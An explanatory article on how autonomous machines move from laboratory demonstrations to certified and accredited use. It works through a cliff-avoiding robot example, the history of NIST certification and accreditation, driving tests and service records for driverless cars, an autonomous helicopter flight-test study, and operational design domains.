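# Certification and accreditation of autonomous systems: from the research laboratory to operational use

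## What verification, validation, certification and accreditation mean

Certification and accreditation are the formal approvals for putting an autonomous machine into use. Even a survey drone or delivery robot that performs well for the engineers who built it normally needs approval before it flies in shared airspace, works among strangers or goes on a military mission. Certification is a formal finding by a responsible party, usually a public authority, that a design meets set requirements, chiefly for safety. Accreditation is an official's decision that a system is acceptable for a specified use. Both rely on evidence from two kinds of engineering work, verification and validation (V&V). Different industries have used these four terms differently, and usage has changed over time.

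### Autonomous machines and automated ones

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions based on what it senses. Engineers have no universally agreed definition, but *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), written for a working group of the engineering society IEEE, reports some consensus that such systems make independent decisions with limited human intervention in unpredictable surroundings.

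Unpredictable surroundings matter most for approval. When the first wave of industrial robots reached factories in the 1970s, their owners kept them in safety cages. The robots' controllers were fairly predictable, but their sensing was poor, and engineers could not verify them well enough to let people stand nearby. Although a caged arm may run all day without an operator, Leahy and colleagues class an assembly-plant robot as automated rather than autonomous, because the plant controls conditions so strictly that engineers can predict every decision the robot makes. A mobile robot that carries linen through a hospital works in less controlled conditions. Doors open and close, people step out of rooms, and the robot's estimate of its own position drifts, so its designers cannot list in advance the situations it will meet.

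Autonomy is separate from intelligence. Very simple machines can behave in complicated ways when they interact with their surroundings, and many artificial intelligence systems never interact with the physical world. An autonomous system may or may not contain a learned component, meaning a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of programming it explicitly.

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the level of autonomy from its scope. The level describes how much a human must stay involved. At the middle levels, an operator monitors the machine and is ready to intervene, while at the highest level the machine performs all its intended tasks alone. The scope describes how many functions the machine handles for itself. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that only crosses a room and avoids obstacles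 has a narrower scope than one that also schedules its cleaning around the household. Designers can trade scope against level, and a machine with a narrow job may need no supervision.

### A robot among cliffs

A toy example from the verification literature makes the remaining terms easier to define. A triangular robot has three wheels and is driven by the rear two. A telescopic pole at the front holds a downward-pointing sensor that uses sound to measure the distance to the floor, so a sudden long reading means a cliff, such as a staircase. The robot's world is flat and has cliffs but no walls. Its only task is to travel from one waypoint to another. It navigates by dead reckoning, estimating its position from its own movements and comparing the estimate with an internal map, and uses the sensor to avoid hazards.

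The robot slides the pole in and out as it drives because it cannot stop instantly. If it moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and then brakes with deceleration *a*, it travels *vt* + *v*²/2*a* before stopping. When it meets a cliff head-on, the sensor must reach at least that far beyond the front wheel, so a longer reach allows a higher speed. For example, if the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at one metre per second squared, it stops in about 23 centimetres from half a metre per second and in 70 centimetres from one metre per second.

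The robot needs autonomy because engineers do not know exactly where every cliff lies relative to its actual path. If they did, they could compute safe routes beforehand and automation would be enough.

### Verification and validation

Verification establishes that a system meets its stated requirements. A requirement states what the system must do or must never do, precisely enough to be checked. For the robot, one requirement might be that it must never fall off a cliff. Engineers can check this by proving it mathematically, either for the robot itself or for a simplified model, by simulating many journeys, or by driving the real robot towards real edges. In practice they combine these methods, because proving a requirement for the complete machine is often infeasible.

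Validation establishes that the requirements and the finished system serve the user's purpose. A robot that never moves would pass verification against the single requirement that it never fall off a cliff, but it would be useless. Only a comparison with what the user wants reveals this problem. Before design begins, the developer and user therefore check that the requirements match the purpose, and after verification they check that the finished system does the job. One way to make the second check is an operational test, in which typical users, rather than the developer, try the complete system in realistic conditions.

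The developer usually does most of the verification, sometimes with an independent team reviewing the results. The user makes the final decision on validation because the user knows best what the machine is for.

Older documents may use these terms differently. The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Computer Security Certification and Accreditation* (1983) used "validation" for correctness with respect to requirements, which is roughly what engineers now call verification, and reserved "verification" for checks of internal consistency during implementation.

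### Certification and accreditation

Fisher and colleagues define certification as a determination by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets out for safe design and operation, so they call certification a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. Certifiers refer to standards, which are documents, usually written by expert panels, that explain how to show compliance. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards offered little or no guidance on autonomy or uncertainty. Certification is not always independent, despite their definition, since American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards.

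A certifier often examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. Engineers in the car industry call those conditions the operational design domain, meaning the place, weather, traffic and time of day in which a system is designed to work. The cliff robot's domain might be dry, level indoor floors with straight-edged stairs. Without a stated domain, a safety claim is hard to check, and people can easily apply it to conditions that the evidence doesn't cover.

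Certifiers decide how much evidence a component needs from its assurance level, a grade based on how bad a failure would be. In civil aviation, software whose failure could be catastrophic is assigned level A, the strictest. Level D, for software whose failure would have minor effects, is the least strict level that still sets objectives the software must meet.

Accreditation is a narrower and more practical decision about whether a particular system should do a particular job, in a particular place, for a particular organisation. The accrediting official considers the technical evidence together with the need for the system, its cost and the remaining risks. An official can also accredit a simulation as good enough for a stated purpose, such as producing test evidence. In a second sense, accreditation means recognition that an assessing body is competent. When a national accreditation body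 accredits a testing laboratory, it approves the laboratory, not the machines tested there. A claim that a product comes with "accredited" test results could use either sense, and the difference matters because a competent laboratory can produce an honest report on a machine that nobody should deploy.

The certification authority usually deals with safety, and the accreditation authority deals with performance and security. These concerns can overlap. For example, a robot that falls off a cliff on the way to its waypoint has failed in both safety and performance.

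### How the phrase came down from computer security

The US government has long used "certification and accreditation" as a set phrase in computing. The National Bureau of Standards' *Glossary for Computer Systems Security* (1976) defined both words, and the Bureau based its 1983 guideline on those definitions. In the guideline, certification meant a technical evaluation of how well a computer system met its security requirements. Accreditation meant management's approval to operate the system, based on that evaluation and other management considerations.

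The National Bureau of Standards held that certification "produces a judgment, a statement of opinion", not a guarantee. Evaluators had to be as independent of the system as possible. The accrediting official needed the power to spend money on fixing deficiencies, since without it nobody could realistically take responsibility for the decision. Auditors could supply findings but could not accredit, because that would compromise their own independence. More sensitive systems required more definitive evidence and a more senior official, which is much the same idea as an assurance level.

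This certifier differs from the one Fisher and colleagues describe. In 1983, a government security evaluator advised a manager, who made the decision, whereas an aviation authority's finding has legal force of its own. People who move between the two fields can easily misunderstand each other, because "certified" can mean either "legally approved" or "evaluated, awaiting a decision".

The successor to the National Bureau of Standards, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a replacement in 2004, and the government withdrew the Bureau's guideline the following February. The new *Guide for the Security Certification and Accreditation of Federal Information Systems* (Ross, Swanson and colleagues, 2004) emphasises risk. The accrediting official explicitly accepts the risk of operating the system and is "fully accountable" for harm to the agency if security fails.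 The official can authorise operation, grant an interim authorisation under specific terms and conditions, or refuse. A footnote treats "accreditation" and "authorization" as synonyms.

NIST (2008) published a draft for a "security authorization process", noting that people then commonly called it certification and accreditation. The finished version, NIST's *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems* (2010), turned the old procedure into six steps: categorise the system, select security controls, implement them, assess them, authorise the system and monitor it. IT Law Wiki's entry on the guide describes the core of the new process as "assessment and authorization", the phrase that replaced "certification and accreditation". NIST regarded the older process as episodic and wanted agencies to monitor their systems continuously after approval.

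NIST issued a further revision in 2018, which uses the term "authorization to operate" (ATO) for the permission that American officials now grant. In September 2025 the Department of War (2025), known until that month as the Department of Defense, announced a successor to the framework for its own systems. It criticized the previous framework for relying too heavily on static checklists and manual work. The replacement is meant to make risk management automated and continuous. It keeps the ATO but is meant to make it a constant state.

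All these documents concern information systems, and none was written to regulate robots. But NIST counted weapons systems and industrial control systems as information systems, which probably helps explain why people who field military robots speak of accreditation at all. Robotics engineers still use the old phrase, although it has been officially retired.

### From the laboratory to approved use

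No single procedure applies to a machine like the cliff robot, and document names vary by industry. To illustrate a generic path, suppose a navy wants the robot to carry spare parts across a depot floor with two open stairwells.

Researchers first demonstrate the robot in the laboratory. They send it towards a waypoint twenty times, past the edge of a raised platform, and it arrives every time. Their laboratory report or conference paper shows that the robot can do the task, but the navy can learn little from it about when the robot will fail.

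The developer and the depot's staff then write a requirements specification, which states that the robot shall reach its destination, shall not fall off cliffs, and shall take no longer than an agreed time. The specification also states the operational design domain. Next, the depot's staff do the first round of validation by reading the requirements and objecting to any that don't match what they need.

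The developer then carries out a hazard assessment, which records what could go wrong and how badly. A robot that falls down a stairwell could injure someone below, so the function that detects drop-offs gets a stricter assurance level than the routine that picks the shorter of two safe routes. The developer writes these decisions into a certification plan, which sets out the evidence that the certifying authority can expect. Doing this early saves money. The National Bureau of Standards cited estimates that changing a computer system already in operation costs at least thirty times as much as making the same change during development.

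The design affects how much evidence the developer must provide. Under run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor takes over from a complex, unverified function when a safety limit is near. Here, a small circuit could cut power to the drive wheels whenever the sensor stops detecting the floor, regardless of the navigation software's commands. If the developer uses a learned component to recognise cliffs, the authority will want learning assurance, which consists of planned checks on the data, the training and the resulting model. These checks replace the line-by-line assurance used for ordinary software.

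The next step is verification. The developer's verification report lists each requirement, how it was checked and the result. A useful report also records failures. For instance, if the robot approaches a stairwell at a narrow angle, a wheel may go over the edge before the sensor in the middle has passed it. The developer then compiles the evidence into the safety case and submits it to the certifying authority, in this example the navy's own safety board. If the board accepts the argument, it issues a certificate, very likely with limits on speed or on the angle of approach.

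The storekeepers then take over for an operational test, which is the second round of validation. For several weeks they load the robot, send it across the depot and work around it, and the testers write an operational test report. The testers may find that the robot meets every requirement but still arrives after the repair crew has left, because nobody asked when the crew goes home. A poor result can mean returning to the specification.

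Finally, the accrediting official receives an accreditation package, which would contain the certificate, the test reports, a security assessment and a list of known weaknesses. The official approves the robot for the depot, approves it for a limited period with conditions, or refuses. An accreditation letter records the decision and, as Howard notes in *Glossary*, the reasons for it. The approval covers only carrying spare parts on that floor. If the storekeepers later want the robot to carry classified equipment along the same route, the safety certificate may well remain valid, but the official must decide whether to approve the new use.

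## Why an approval can be no stronger than the verification behind it

An approval changes what people may do with a machine, but it leaves the machine as it was. On the day the navy's safety board signs the cliff robot's certificate, the robot is as likely to go over an edge as it was the day before. The signature adds a claim, backed by someone's authority, about how the robot will behave from then on. The argument that this claim depends on verification has three premises and a conclusion:

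1. An approver answers for behaviour that has not happened yet.
2. A few successful demonstrations do not show how a machine will behave across all the conditions in which the approval lets people use it.
3. Only evidence tied to stated requirements supports a claim that wide.
4. Therefore an approval is worth no more than the verification behind it.

An approval's worth here means how strong a reason it provides to expect acceptable behaviour. This is separate from its legal force, which may be considerable even when the certificate is badly supported. Verification sets only an upper limit on that worth, since an approval can be worth less than its verification if the requirements were wrong.

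Approvers are, almost by definition, responsible for what a system does after they approve it. The official who lets the robot into the depot is approving next month's journeys, and its past journeys matter to her only as evidence of how those will go.

The robot's twenty laboratory runs are weak evidence of that kind. Even if the depot were exactly like the laboratory, twenty runs without a fall would not rule out a fall in about one journey in seven, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. Fisher and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about a more elaborate method, in which software builds a model of a system from logs of its real runs and a second program checks the model against the rules. Even if every step worked, the result would cover only the runs in the logs.

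Autonomy makes the problem worse. Engineers can rehearse a conventional spacecraft's fixed list of commands on the ground before operators send it. An autonomous craft receives a goal and chooses its own commands based on what it senses along the way, so nobody knows beforehand which of the many possible lists to rehearse.

Evidence tied to a requirement can cover more cases because it includes a reason to expect untested cases to turn out like the tested ones. For example, the robot may be required to stop before any edge it meets head-on. Suppose engineers establish that on the depot's floors it always reacts within 0.2 seconds and brakes at one metre per second squared or better, and that its sensor reaches half a metre beyond the front wheel. The robot's stopping-distance formula then gives a speed limit of about 0.82 metres per second. Below that speed, the robot stops in time on every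 head-on approach, including those nobody has tested. A critic can challenge the braking figure separately, for instance by pointing to a wet floor, whereas a record of twenty successful runs contains no comparable assumption to challenge. But the calculation covers only the head-on approaches named in the requirement, so it doesn't apply when the robot meets an edge at an angle.

### The same argument inside the laboratory

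A researcher who borrows a colleague's software depends on its verification much as a certifying official does. Suppose she has written a path planner and tries it on a robot that uses a colleague's obstacle-avoidance routine. The robot hits a table leg. If nobody has verified the routine, she can't tell whether her planner produced an unreasonable path or the routine is bad at detecting thin objects. Successes are just as hard to interpret, because the routine may have been compensating for a poor planner.

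If a researcher builds a planner on a borrowed routine that has been verified, she knows when the routine fails, perhaps with objects narrower than three centimetres at more than walking pace. She can then avoid those circumstances or design around them, and judge the planner on its merits. If the routine has not been verified, its unknown failures carry over into her planner and to whoever borrows it next.

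*Verification of autonomous systems* (Redfield, Olszewska and colleagues, 2024) calls verification a bottleneck in getting such systems out of the laboratory "because we cannot explain why they fail". A researcher who knows that a routine always misses glass doors can plan around it, but she can't do much if she knows only that it occasionally misses something.

### A long record of service

The obvious reply to the premise about demonstrations is to collect many more of them. Waymo, Google's robotaxi affiliate, had covered hundreds of millions of driverless kilometres in the United States by March 2026, according to TÜV Nord's *Are things finally on the move?* (2026). The company itself claims that its cars are much safer than human drivers. Still, a record of that size has an advantage over any engineer's argument because it includes situations that nobody thought to write down, in the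 proportions in which they occur on real streets. It also doesn't require anyone to understand the software.

A driverless car's operating record comes too late for the first approval, because someone must allow the car to drive empty before that record can exist. Kilometres driven with a safety driver on board reflect the performance of the car and the driver together. A record also covers only particular software on particular roads, and because deaths are rare, drawing any conclusion about them requires enormous distances.

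Under the British government's June 2026 draft safety principles, automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", according to National Law Review's *UK Government Opens Consultation on Draft Safety Principles for Automated Vehicles*. Any comparison with human drivers should use data from comparable locations and circumstances.

The mobility organisation johanna.be tested Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise, on Belgian streets. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving*, the car exceeded the limit in 55 per cent of the cases tested in 30 km/h zones. It also repeatedly tried to overtake cyclists in streets where Belgian law forbids it. The test was small and did not measure crashes, but it revealed the overtaking fault, which no amount of driving in places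 without such streets would have done.

If an approver fixes the software version, the roads and the acceptable rate of harm, the driving record becomes a statistical check against a stated requirement, which is verification. Without those details, even a very long record is only a demonstration.

### A test like a pilot's or a driver's

An examiner watches a candidate drive for a short while, and the state then lets that person drive for decades in places the examiner never saw, without verifying how they will perform there. This practice raises the question of why a short demonstration should not also be enough to approve an autonomous system.

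Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan argued for a driving test for machines in 2015. The university's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* gives one of their reasons: sensors, maps and algorithms differ between manufacturers, so performance on the road will differ too. Henry Liu, another proponent, told Fortune (2024) that a company ready for large-scale deployment should find a basic competency test easy, though he conceded that no test could prevent all crashes. Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggested that driving exams may build trust better than technical checklists do, but building trust is different from showing that the machine is trustworthy.

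An outsider can test the whole machine without access to the developer's files, and a bad machine may fail within minutes, but a pass is harder to interpret. InsideEVs' *Hyundai Ioniq 5 Robotaxi Passes Simulated Driving Test In Las Vegas* describes a robotaxi that completed a licence exam on a closed course without a mistake, and it's not obvious how much a city should conclude from that.

### A helicopter that chose its own landing zones

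In the US Navy and Marine Corps, only a qualified helicopter aircraft commander may make certain decisions, such as where to land on unprepared ground. Aircraft commanders use a checklist of size, slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power. Their qualification depends largely on trust. A candidate must log the hours and know the procedures, but the commanding officer grants the final designation only when satisfied with the candidate's judgement when things go wrong.

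In *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification* (2020), Costello, Jewell and Xu asked whether an autonomous helicopter could earn clearance for this task through the navy's existing flight tests. The helicopter was a modified UH-1, large enough to carry passengers. Aurora Flight Sciences had fitted it with a laser scanner and decision software for a research demonstration, and a qualified safety pilot was on board throughout. Costello and colleagues took 21 flights from 2017 and 2018, none of them made for the study, and sorted them into two groups, as if the navy had run a developer's test and then an operational test.

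Six scripted flights at Quantico, Virginia, replaced the developer's test. The test team put equipment cases in the landing zones and drove a golf cart into the helicopter's path to see whether it would break off its approach. Costello and colleagues set the pass mark at 25 autonomous landings, with the safety pilot never having to abort an approach because the software had broken a requirement. The helicopter made 33 landings with no such aborts, so they judged it a pass. But the software stopped looking for a better landing spot once it found one within its limits. On the first flight, the pilot overrode its choice twice, once because the spot was too close to a road and once because it was too close to people.

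The other 15 flights took place around a Marine exercise at Twentynine Palms, in the Californian desert. Marines chose the landing zones, and the safety pilot's opinion replaced the contract as the standard. The helicopter made 46 autonomous landings (the flight-by-flight figures add up to 47), one of them in dust so thick that the pilot called it a full brownout. Vegetation caused more trouble. Aurora had programmed the software to treat an 11-inch object as an obstacle and keep well clear of it, so it rejected zones full of shrubs and tumbleweed where a trained pilot would have landed. On one flight the Marines had marked the landing spot with sandbags, which is standard practice, but the software classed them as an obstruction and picked another spot. On another flight the pilot had to take over to deliver water.

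Senior officers who qualify human commanders reviewed the results and agreed unanimously that the system fell short. Costello and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable for the mission and that the navy would not clear it.

The study's findings are easy to overstate. The helicopter failed in the desert mostly by not landing, and none of its decisions there would have been unsafe. It was a technology demonstrator with deliberately wide margins, including a slope limit of three degrees on an aircraft that can handle six. The same safety pilot flew every flight, although a committee of flight-test experts drew the conclusions, and no human pilots flew the same zones for comparison. The study shows a failure of validation, in which a machine met its requirements and still couldn't do the job, rather than a dangerous machine passing a skills test.

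It also gives some support to the skills test, because experienced people watching the machine at work noticed what the contract's requirements had missed.

### Why passing a human's test supports less when the candidate is a machine

A driving examiner sees very little of the candidate's driving but already knows a great deal about people. Someone who can park and yield correctly will almost certainly also recognise a child in a carnival costume and want to stay alive. The test checks the few things on which people differ and assumes the abilities and motives they share.

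Philip Koopman (2018), in *A Driver Test For Self-Driving Cars Isn't Enough*, writes that the road test is half of a driver's licence and "being 16" is the other half. A twelve-year-old who drives well still can't get a licence, because the state also wants drivers to be mature enough to notice that something is wrong and improvise. Age is a rough proxy for that maturity in people, but there is no such proxy for software. Koopman adds that an acceptance test can prove a machine unsafe, if it has a mishap during the test, but cannot prove it safe.

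Licensing people for a profession also involves more than an exam. NCME's *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work on testing, describes credentialing as verifying all the credentials a job requires, including education.

Fisher and colleagues list traits that human licensing assumes but a machine may lack. A pilot can recognise a bad sound they have never heard before, and would notice a missing wing even though no rule tells pilots to check for one. They cite a flight on which an engine exploded and set off a mass of seemingly unrelated alerts; the pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Even a test of the right trait may measure something else in software. A written exam works on people partly because their limited memory forces them to reason, while a program could store every answer and be unable to apply any of them.

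The comparison sometimes favours software. Fisher and colleagues point out that examiners do not need to check software for a big ego or an impulsive temper, as they might with a person.

A teenager who drives all summer in sunshine becomes somewhat better prepared for rain, but Sivak and Schoettle argued that a driverless car does not improve in rough conditions by driving in good ones, according to Fortune (2015), which acknowledged that machine learning might change this. If an examiner misses a flaw in a driverless car, the company can copy it into every car it sells, whereas a human licence covers only one driver.

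Road tests are still useful. *Toward a Framework for Highly Automated Vehicle Safety Validation* (Koopman and Wagner, 2018) includes a "driver test" in its validation plan, alongside monitoring over the vehicle's life and checks that the vehicle passes "the right tests for the right reason". Fisher and colleagues would use human licensing as a source of requirements. They would list what the human exam assesses, add the unstated assumptions behind it, and find a way to check each item in the machine.

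The most developed licensing scheme for machines consists almost entirely of verification. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016), written for the US Air Force's research laboratory, proposes licensing a drone first for light winds over flat ground, then for stronger winds or obstacles but not both together, and only later for general use. To earn each licence, the developer must set explicit requirements, use mathematical methods during development, and run tests that compare the machine's behaviour with an independent model of what it should do. The machine is then monitored in operation, and systems that go on learning need periodic recertification.

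### A careful development process

Another rival approach is to assess how people made the product instead of requiring evidence about the product itself. This has a respectable history in life-critical software, because a few tests reveal little about millions of possible states and sloppy work tends to leave faults throughout the code. Koopman suggests that good engineering process is the closest machine equivalent to a human driver's being 16. Software standards in aviation and the car industry are based on similar reasoning.

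But a team can follow every step of a process and still build the wrong system. Better documentation would not have enabled the helicopter to interpret the sandbags correctly. Tate and colleagues report that purely process-based assurance came to seem inadequate as safety-critical systems in aviation, medicine and civil engineering grew more complex. They favour combining evidence about the process with evidence about the product, and adding an argument that connects both to a specific claim.

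Process evidence seems best treated as support for verification. Much of what a good process requires is itself verification, such as reviews and tests traced to requirements. The rest, such as version control and independent checking, gives an approver reason to believe the test reports but cannot replace verification.

### Liability and insurance

Liability is the most radical alternative because it removes the approver, so no official has to predict anything. The developer puts the machine into use and pays for the harm it does, and an insurer with its own money at stake prices the risk. The decision to release the machine then rests with the developer, who knows it better than any official could, and useful machines don't have to wait for approval. For a robot vacuum cleaner, a system close to this seems adequate.

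Liability works less well when the harm is death or the damages exceed what the company owns. A start-up with ten million dollars can't lose more than that, so the threat of a larger judgment doesn't make it more careful. Insurance helps with the compensation, but the insurer has to estimate the future losses of a machine with no claims history. It can either guess or ask for engineering evidence, and if it asks, it needs verification for the same reason an approver does.

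Some of the caution that people attribute to liability may also come from fear of losing permission to operate. A commentary by the law firm Dentons, republished by SaportaReport, argues that companies with small fleets of autonomous vehicles are under great pressure to avoid accidents, largely because they fear that one accident could lead to a suspension of testing or to heavier regulation. It expects this pressure to weaken as fleets grow. The fear of losing permission depends on there being an authority with the power to withdraw it.

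Britain still requires approval in advance and handles responsibility separately. Mondaq's *Robotaxis, ADAS And The Regulatory Framework For Self-driving Vehicles In Great Britain* explains that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle must be authorised before it may drive itself, and must be shown, at a minimum, to be able to do so safely and legally. The Act also gives drivers immunity, although many of its provisions were not yet in force in early 2026.

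### Which rivals replace verification

Of the four, only liability can do without verification, because it makes no claim about how the machine will behave in future. Society learns how the machine behaves from the harm it causes, then settles who pays. That makes sense where harms are small and easy to compensate, but it is a poor choice for a helicopter full of passengers. A service record or a skills test supports a claim about future behaviour to the extent that someone has tied it to requirements and conditions, which makes it a form of verification. Process evidence supplements verification but does not replace it.

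The premise that most needs revising is that only evidence tied to stated requirements counts. The naval officers wanted judgement, which Costello and colleagues call an intangible that is hard to quantify or program. Parts of it can be written as requirements once somebody has seen the failure, such as ignoring tumbleweed, treating sandbags as a marker and continuing to look for a better spot, but the list may never be complete. An approver can respond by narrowing the permission. Costello and colleagues suggest using the commanders' checklist as a set of limits within which the software may decide for itself, and having it return to known behaviour whenever it reaches one. The navy would then have to verify only what the helicopter will not do, and a pilot would still make the decisions that nobody has managed to write down.

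## Stating what the system must do, and under what conditions

Verification compares a machine with a written statement of what it should do, so it can't assess behaviour that the statement doesn't cover. Leahy and colleagues treat precise, consistent and complete requirements as a prerequisite for verifying an autonomous system. A proof needs a property to prove, and a tester needs to know which outcomes count as failures. If nobody has decided whether the cliff robot may leave its load at the top of a stairwell, a tester who sees it do so can't mark the run as a pass or a fail.

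In *Assuring Autonomy for Defense Systems*, Redfield gives the example of a robot picking up a cup. Engineers can test whether the robot is able to pick up a cup and which cup it picks, but they also need to know whether it should be picking up a cup at all. A robot can get this wrong simply because its makers misunderstood the job, and Redfield considers that failure particularly troublesome in autonomous systems.

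### Why autonomy makes requirements hard to write

People choose autonomy for situations they can't list in advance, but the usual verification processes require a complete description of what the machine should do in every situation. A developer can avoid writing one by specifying only outcomes, as the depot's specification for the cliff robot does, and leaving the software to balance safety against speed during operation.

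Outcomes this broad are hard to check, so the developer adds detail, which soon becomes the design. Suppose the specification says that on detecting a cliff the robot shall reverse one metre and turn right. A tester can check that easily, but the writer has chosen the solution, and it may be a bad one. The robot has no rear sensor, so in a depot with two stairwells it could meet the requirement and still reverse into the second stairwell. If the user would not object to the robot getting the same result in another way, the sentence probably belongs in the design.

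Users also leave goals unstated. A scientist asks an underwater vehicle to survey a stretch of seabed, and it covers every metre but runs out of power under the ice with the data still on board, so she gets no data. She never asked for the data to come back because a human assistant would not have needed telling. A similar problem arose when the autonomous helicopter treated the Marines' sandbags as an obstruction.

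### The cliff robot in numbers

Nobody can test the requirement "The robot shall not fall off cliffs" as written, because it covers every cliff, floor and speed. Some arithmetic makes it testable. The dimensions here are invented for illustration, and the calculation comes from no published source.

Take a version of the robot whose sensor is 0.6 metres ahead of the rear axle and whose front wheel is 0.2 metres ahead of it. The rear wheels are 0.2 metres either side of the centre line. The robot reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at one metre per second squared, so from a speed of *v* metres per second it stops in

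*d* = 0.1*v* + *v*²/2 metres.

Let *θ* be the angle between the cliff edge and a line straight across the robot's path. At 0° the robot meets the edge head-on, and at 90° it is driving alongside it. The sensor detects the edge when the edge is 0.6 metres ahead of the rear axle, measured along the centre line. A slanting edge is nearer on one side. In front of the rear wheel on that side, it is closer by 0.2 tan *θ*. That wheel stays on the floor if

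0.6 − *d* ≥ 0.2 tan *θ*.

The front wheel runs along the centre line, 0.4 metres behind the sensor, so *d* can't exceed 0.4 metres at any angle.

| Speed (m/s) | Stopping distance (m) | Largest safe angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 45° |
| 0.54 | 0.20 | 63° |
| 0.3 | 0.08 | 69° |
| close to 0 | close to 0 | 71° |

Above 0.8 metres per second, the front wheel goes over the edge even when the robot approaches head-on. Slowing from 0.8 to 0.54 metres per second lets the robot approach safely at angles up to 18 degrees further from head-on, but slowing from there to a crawl adds only about eight degrees. Past roughly 71 degrees, a rear wheel drops over the edge before the sensor reaches it, however slowly the robot moves. A depot robot might approach at such an angle every day by drifting slightly towards a stairwell while driving beside it.

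The figures in the table leave no margin, so a developer might choose 0.5 metres per second and 60 degrees, which leaves a margin of about eight centimetres. The requirement would then be that, on dry, level floors, when driving straight at no more than 0.5 metres per second, the robot shall stop before any straight edge it meets within 60 degrees of head-on. Engineers can test this at 0 degrees and at 60 degrees on each side. The geometry is a reason to accept the angles in between, but not to accept 75 degrees.

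The requirement "shall not fall off cliffs" has become a tested limit on speed and terrain. The developer is responsible for the speed limit. Responsibility for the terrain limit lies largely with the depot, which has to put a rail along the sides of each stairwell or keep the robot away.

### The operational design domain

The dry floor and the 60-degree limit begin to define an operational design domain, the stated conditions in which a system is designed to work. The engineering society SAE's formal definition, which covers driving features, also includes the presence or absence of particular road features among these conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency applies a similar definition to any AI-based system, according to *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026).

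The United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises the draft rules, which require manufacturers to describe a car's operating domain: geographic limits, road types and speed limits, weather and lighting, and other road users. The international standard ISO 34503 offers a common vocabulary for these descriptions. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) explains that the standard covers cars that drive themselves only in some conditions, because a car that could drive anywhere would have no limits to describe.

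Developers still have to decide which conditions matter. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) proposes tracing the chain of causes behind each hazard and setting limits on the conditions that contribute to it. For the cliff robot, this would mean setting limits on the angle of the edge and the grip of the floor, but not on the colour of the stairs, since the sensor uses sound.

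Every description leaves something out, so readers need a rule for conditions it doesn't mention. OpenODD, an industry format, allows two, according to *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025). Under a restrictive definition, anything unmentioned is outside the domain, and under a permissive one it is inside. If the depot's description doesn't mention oil on the floor, the first rule excludes an oily floor and the second allows it. The restrictive rule seems the safer basis for an approval. Applied literally, however, it would exclude every real depot, because no list covers everything in a building.

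Lists are also bad at describing combinations of conditions. A car may cope with low sun or a wet road alone, but not with the glare when they coincide. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that such complexity needs descriptions that are more general than tree-like lists and also capture how things relate to each other.

The method works best where someone controls the conditions. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a railway application that analyses images of parts. Domain experts set limits on brightness and allowed the part to rotate by up to 30 degrees either way and shift by up to five millimetres. Whoever positions the camera can keep to those limits.

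A home has no equivalent of the camera operator. Public authorities mark and classify roads, but a household may move the furniture, buy a rug or have a toddler to stay without telling the robot's manufacturer. If the manufacturer excludes open stairs, loose cables and small children from the stated conditions of use, the product will suit very few homes, and the manufacturer can't reasonably advertise it to families. If it includes them, it has to verify how the robot behaves around them.

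On the seabed, it is hard to know whether the stated conditions hold. Karsai, in *Autonomy and Safe Artificial Intelligence*, lists side currents, fishing nets, scarce and noisy sensors, and communications so poor that remote control requires a tether. A limit such as "currents below half a metre per second" is useful for planning a dive, but it is not much use during the dive if the vehicle can't measure the current reliably and no operator can see it.

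Weather can push a machine out of its domain in the middle of a task. Suppose a car's domain includes light rain but not heavy rain, and it runs into a cloudburst while travelling at 30 metres per second. If it brakes steadily and takes ten seconds to stop, it travels 150 metres in conditions that its designers excluded. They must show that it can at least stop safely in heavy rain, even though it is not allowed to start a journey in it. The British government's draft principles, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), would require cars to have strategies for when they risk exceeding their limits. Those strategies, and the monitors that trigger them, must also be verified.

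### Leaving the domain, or describing it wrongly

If someone mops the depot floor, the robot is outside its domain, because the description requires a dry floor. The staff can stop the robot and wait for the floor to dry.

Suppose builders stretch a plastic dust sheet over an open stairwell. The floor is dry and level, the edge is straight, and the robot approaches it head-on below the speed limit. The sheet reflects sound, so the sensor reports a floor, and the robot drives onto it and falls. The robot stayed within the domain as written, but the description was wrong because it relied on an unstated assumption that anything that returns an echo will also hold the robot's weight.

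If a system has left its envelope, the description and the approval still stand. If the envelope was badly modelled, the developer has to correct the description and recheck every piece of evidence that relied on it. A monitor that checks for wet floors would not detect the dust sheet, because nobody specified sheets as a condition to check for. Leahy and colleagues call for methods that can distinguish the two failures, and point out that existing monitors aren't designed to do this.

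After an accident, a developer may also be tempted to claim that the conditions were always outside the domain. Adding "no dust sheets" after the fall corrects the description for future use, but the certificate was still based on the wrong description. Approvers can guard against such claims by keeping a dated copy of the description they approved.

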